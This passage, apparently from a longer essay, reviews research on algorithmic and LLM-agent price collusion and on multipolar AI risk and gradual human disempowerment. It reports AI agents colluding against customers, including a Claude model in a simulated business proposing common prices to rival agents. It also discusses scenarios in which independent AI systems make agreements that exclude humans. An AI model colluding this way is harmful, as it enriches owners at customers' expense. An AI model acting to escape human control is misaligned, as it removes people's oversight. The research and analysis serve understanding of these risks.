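Software can reach a result similar to the delegates' deliberate agreement in Berlin without anyone asking for it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated a market in which two sellers each used a learning program to set prices. The programs used Q-learning, a method that continually updates its estimate of the long-term profit from each price, given the prices in the previous round. They started with no knowledge of the market, could not send messages and had no instructions to cooperate.

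To measure the outcome, the researchers used

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ),

where π is the average profit, πᴺ is the profit under ordinary competition and πᴹ is the profit if the two sellers acted as one monopolist. Full competition gives 0 and perfect collusion gives 1. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting of the programs, and the averages ranged from 0.70 to 0.90.

High prices can also result from poor learning, so the researchers tested for retaliation by forcing one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and in most cases both returned to their old prices after five to seven rounds. More than 95% of the time, the forced cut lost money for the program that made it. Programs with no memory, which could not retaliate, charged close to competitive prices. The others had evidently learned to use the threat of retaliation, which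 also supports cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

These programs usually needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, which would be impractical for most firms. Language models start with far more knowledge. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave each of two sellers a GPT-4 agent instructed to maximise long-run profit. The agents saw each other's past prices but couldn't communicate in any other way. The researchers tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of 300 rounds for each.

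Prices ended up above the competitive level under both versions of the instructions, but they were lower when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a rival usually increases sales. When the instructions only repeated that profit mattered, the two sellers together earned nearly as much as a monopolist. When the researchers went back to earlier rounds and replaced an agent's written plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agents charged substantially more. The main findings also held with GPT-5.2.

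Some evidence comes from real markets. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They couldn't see which stations used it, so they looked for stations whose pricing changed abruptly in at least two ways within four weeks, for example by responding faster to both rivals and the weather. About a fifth of stations fitted this pattern. Because stations that adopt software may differ from others anyway, the researchers used adoption across each station's brand to help isolate the software's effect.

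Two members of the team, Clark and Ershov (2023), estimate in a summary also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that profit margins rose by roughly 15% on average. Stations without a local competitor saw no rise. In places with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, and margins were then almost 40% higher than where none had. Stations in those places also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately. This fits tacit collusion well, though they know of no direct evidence that any of the companies acted anticompetitively.

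Collusion gets harder as the number of sellers grows, just as treaties do. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tested agents based on a DeepSeek model, with ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds for each size of market. The table sets its results beside those for the simpler learning programs:

| Sellers | Δ for Q-learning programs | Average rounds before language models colluded steadily |
|---|---|---|
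| **2** | 0.85 | 195 |
| **3** | 0.64 | 208 |
| **4** | 0.56 | 542 |
| **5** | No figure | Never within 1,000 rounds |

A world with more AI systems could therefore be worse at keeping the peace and better at protecting customers. Openness can also both help and harm people. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that agents kept prices high when they saw the full record of a rival's prices, while agents that saw only summaries of their own results moved towards competitive prices. Germany requires petrol stations to disclose their prices, which was meant to help drivers but also lets pricing software detect every price cut. Inspections that help AI systems keep a disarmament treaty could likewise help them keep an agreement that harms people.

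Other experiments look more like Berlin. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that could sell several products divided the market between them. Agents that can talk may also collude more directly. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a test by Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 4.6, running a simulated vending business, proposed common prices to rival agents. The model later noted that "my pricing coordination worked."

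In all these cases, the software enriched its owners at their customers' expense. This is good evidence that rival owner-controlled systems can coordinate against outsiders while each does what its owner wants, but much weaker evidence that AI systems would join forces against their own owners. Regulators can also respond, for example by testing pricing programs before companies use them, as Clark and Ershov suggest, but no regulator has authority over both the United States and China.

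### Rivals as checks on one another

A singleton would have no rivals to collude with, but *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds work on emerging technologies, argues that a single controller has dangers that people have neglected. It could fix its own values permanently. The contest to run it would attract ruthless people, and outsiders would have one obvious target to attack or blackmail. It would probably test its AI less thoroughly than many rivals would. The post argues only that the possibility that many systems would be safer deserves more attention, not that they would be.

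Suppose each superintelligent system has a 10% chance of having dangerous aims, so a single system in charge poses a 10% risk. With five systems whose faults are independent, the risk falls to about 0.9% if a safe majority can contain the others, because at least three would have to be dangerous. But if one dangerous system can destroy everyone, the risk rises to 41%. If all five come from similar training and have the same hidden flaw, a majority vote is no protection.

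Where defence is strong enough, having many systems also gives developers time to learn. While other systems keep an early system in check, developers can study its faults and correct them in the next one. A singleton with the same faults might prevent them from ever building another.

Rivalry can also help outsiders directly. Ethiopia bought rifles from competing European suppliers, including Italy, and used them to defeat an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. It was one of the few African states to keep its independence. People might similarly get better terms from AI systems that compete for their business or political support. But people would need something to offer, and the systems would have to prefer dealing with them to dealing with each other. For example, an AI system that found a dangerous fault in a rival could warn people, or keep quiet in return for a share of the rival's resources.

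### Losing influence without a conspiracy

Competition can also harm people even if AI systems never collude. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments, economies and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies depend on workers and customers, and governments depend on taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending.

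If AI systems do the work better and more cheaply, a company that insists on human workers or close human supervision loses business to one that doesn't. Governments face the same pressure from rival states. As people's wages fall, they lose power as consumers. Governments raise more of their money from AI companies and have less reason to listen to voters. An automated force might obey an order to fire on a crowd, which human police and soldiers can refuse. All of this can happen without any AI system disobeying anyone, and each step may look sensible to whoever takes it.

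Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people can rely on one part of society to rescue another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. This replaces the lost wages, but citizens now depend for their living on a government that no longer depends on them for revenue. The companies can also use their growing wealth to influence the government.

Rising prices are a serious problem for Hanson's comfortable retirement, even if AI systems scrupulously respect property. Suppose people's income grows 5% a year, while competition from AI systems raises the prices of land and energy by 15% a year. After ten years, they could buy only about 40% as much of either. People who own land or power stations would do much better. The law might also become too complicated for people to understand without AI help, so they might not know when somebody had broken it.

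The best historical support for the theory comes from countries whose governments rely on oil revenue instead of taxes and are often less answerable to their citizens. Norway is an exception. It was already a stable democracy when it found large oil fields in 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests institutions can survive if they are strong before the money arrives, which is close to Hanson's reason for wanting to preserve the law. But Norway's government still needed Norwegians to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so its example doesn't show whether institutions would survive if a government didn't need its citizens.

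*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long pause would give people time to notice their declining influence and respond. Owners could also agree to keep people in jobs such as judge or military commander. But each owner would give up speed or money in the hope that its rivals did the same, as the labs are now trying to do.

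### Who would be outside the deal

If owners controlled the systems, some people would be represented in the negotiations. The most exposed would be the owners' own citizens and the populations of countries without such systems, as Africans were at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85. In 1820, Austria, Prussia and Russia declared that they could intervene against revolutions in other states. The next year, Austrian troops overthrew a constitutional government in Naples. Peace among the three monarchies made it easier for them to help other rulers against their subjects. Governments with superintelligent systems could make a similar pact, and they might no longer need their citizens' labour or obedience.

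Citizens have the best chance of preventing this while their governments still depend on them. They could demand laws on who may give orders to military AI, courts able to enforce those laws, and AI systems that refuse orders to attack the public. The kind of competition that Kulveit and colleagues describe could weaken these protections, so rival states would probably have to adopt them together.

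Independent AI systems could make agreements that exclude all humans, including the people who built them. Elections and courts would restrain the systems only if the systems chose to respect those institutions. Otherwise, people would depend on at least some of the systems caring about them, or on the systems' fear of setting a precedent that could later be used against them. Mergers among the systems could remove that fear.

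Even one such system could make a large difference. Suppose, as in the earlier merger example, that each aim's benefit is the square root of the resources spent on it. If two systems that don't care about people each get 45% of the weight in a joint successor, and a third that cares only about people gets 10%, the successor would spend about 2.4 of its 100 units of resources on people. In a world as rich as Hanson expects, that might pay for a comfortable retirement. Without the third system, the merger could go just as smoothly and leave people with nothing.
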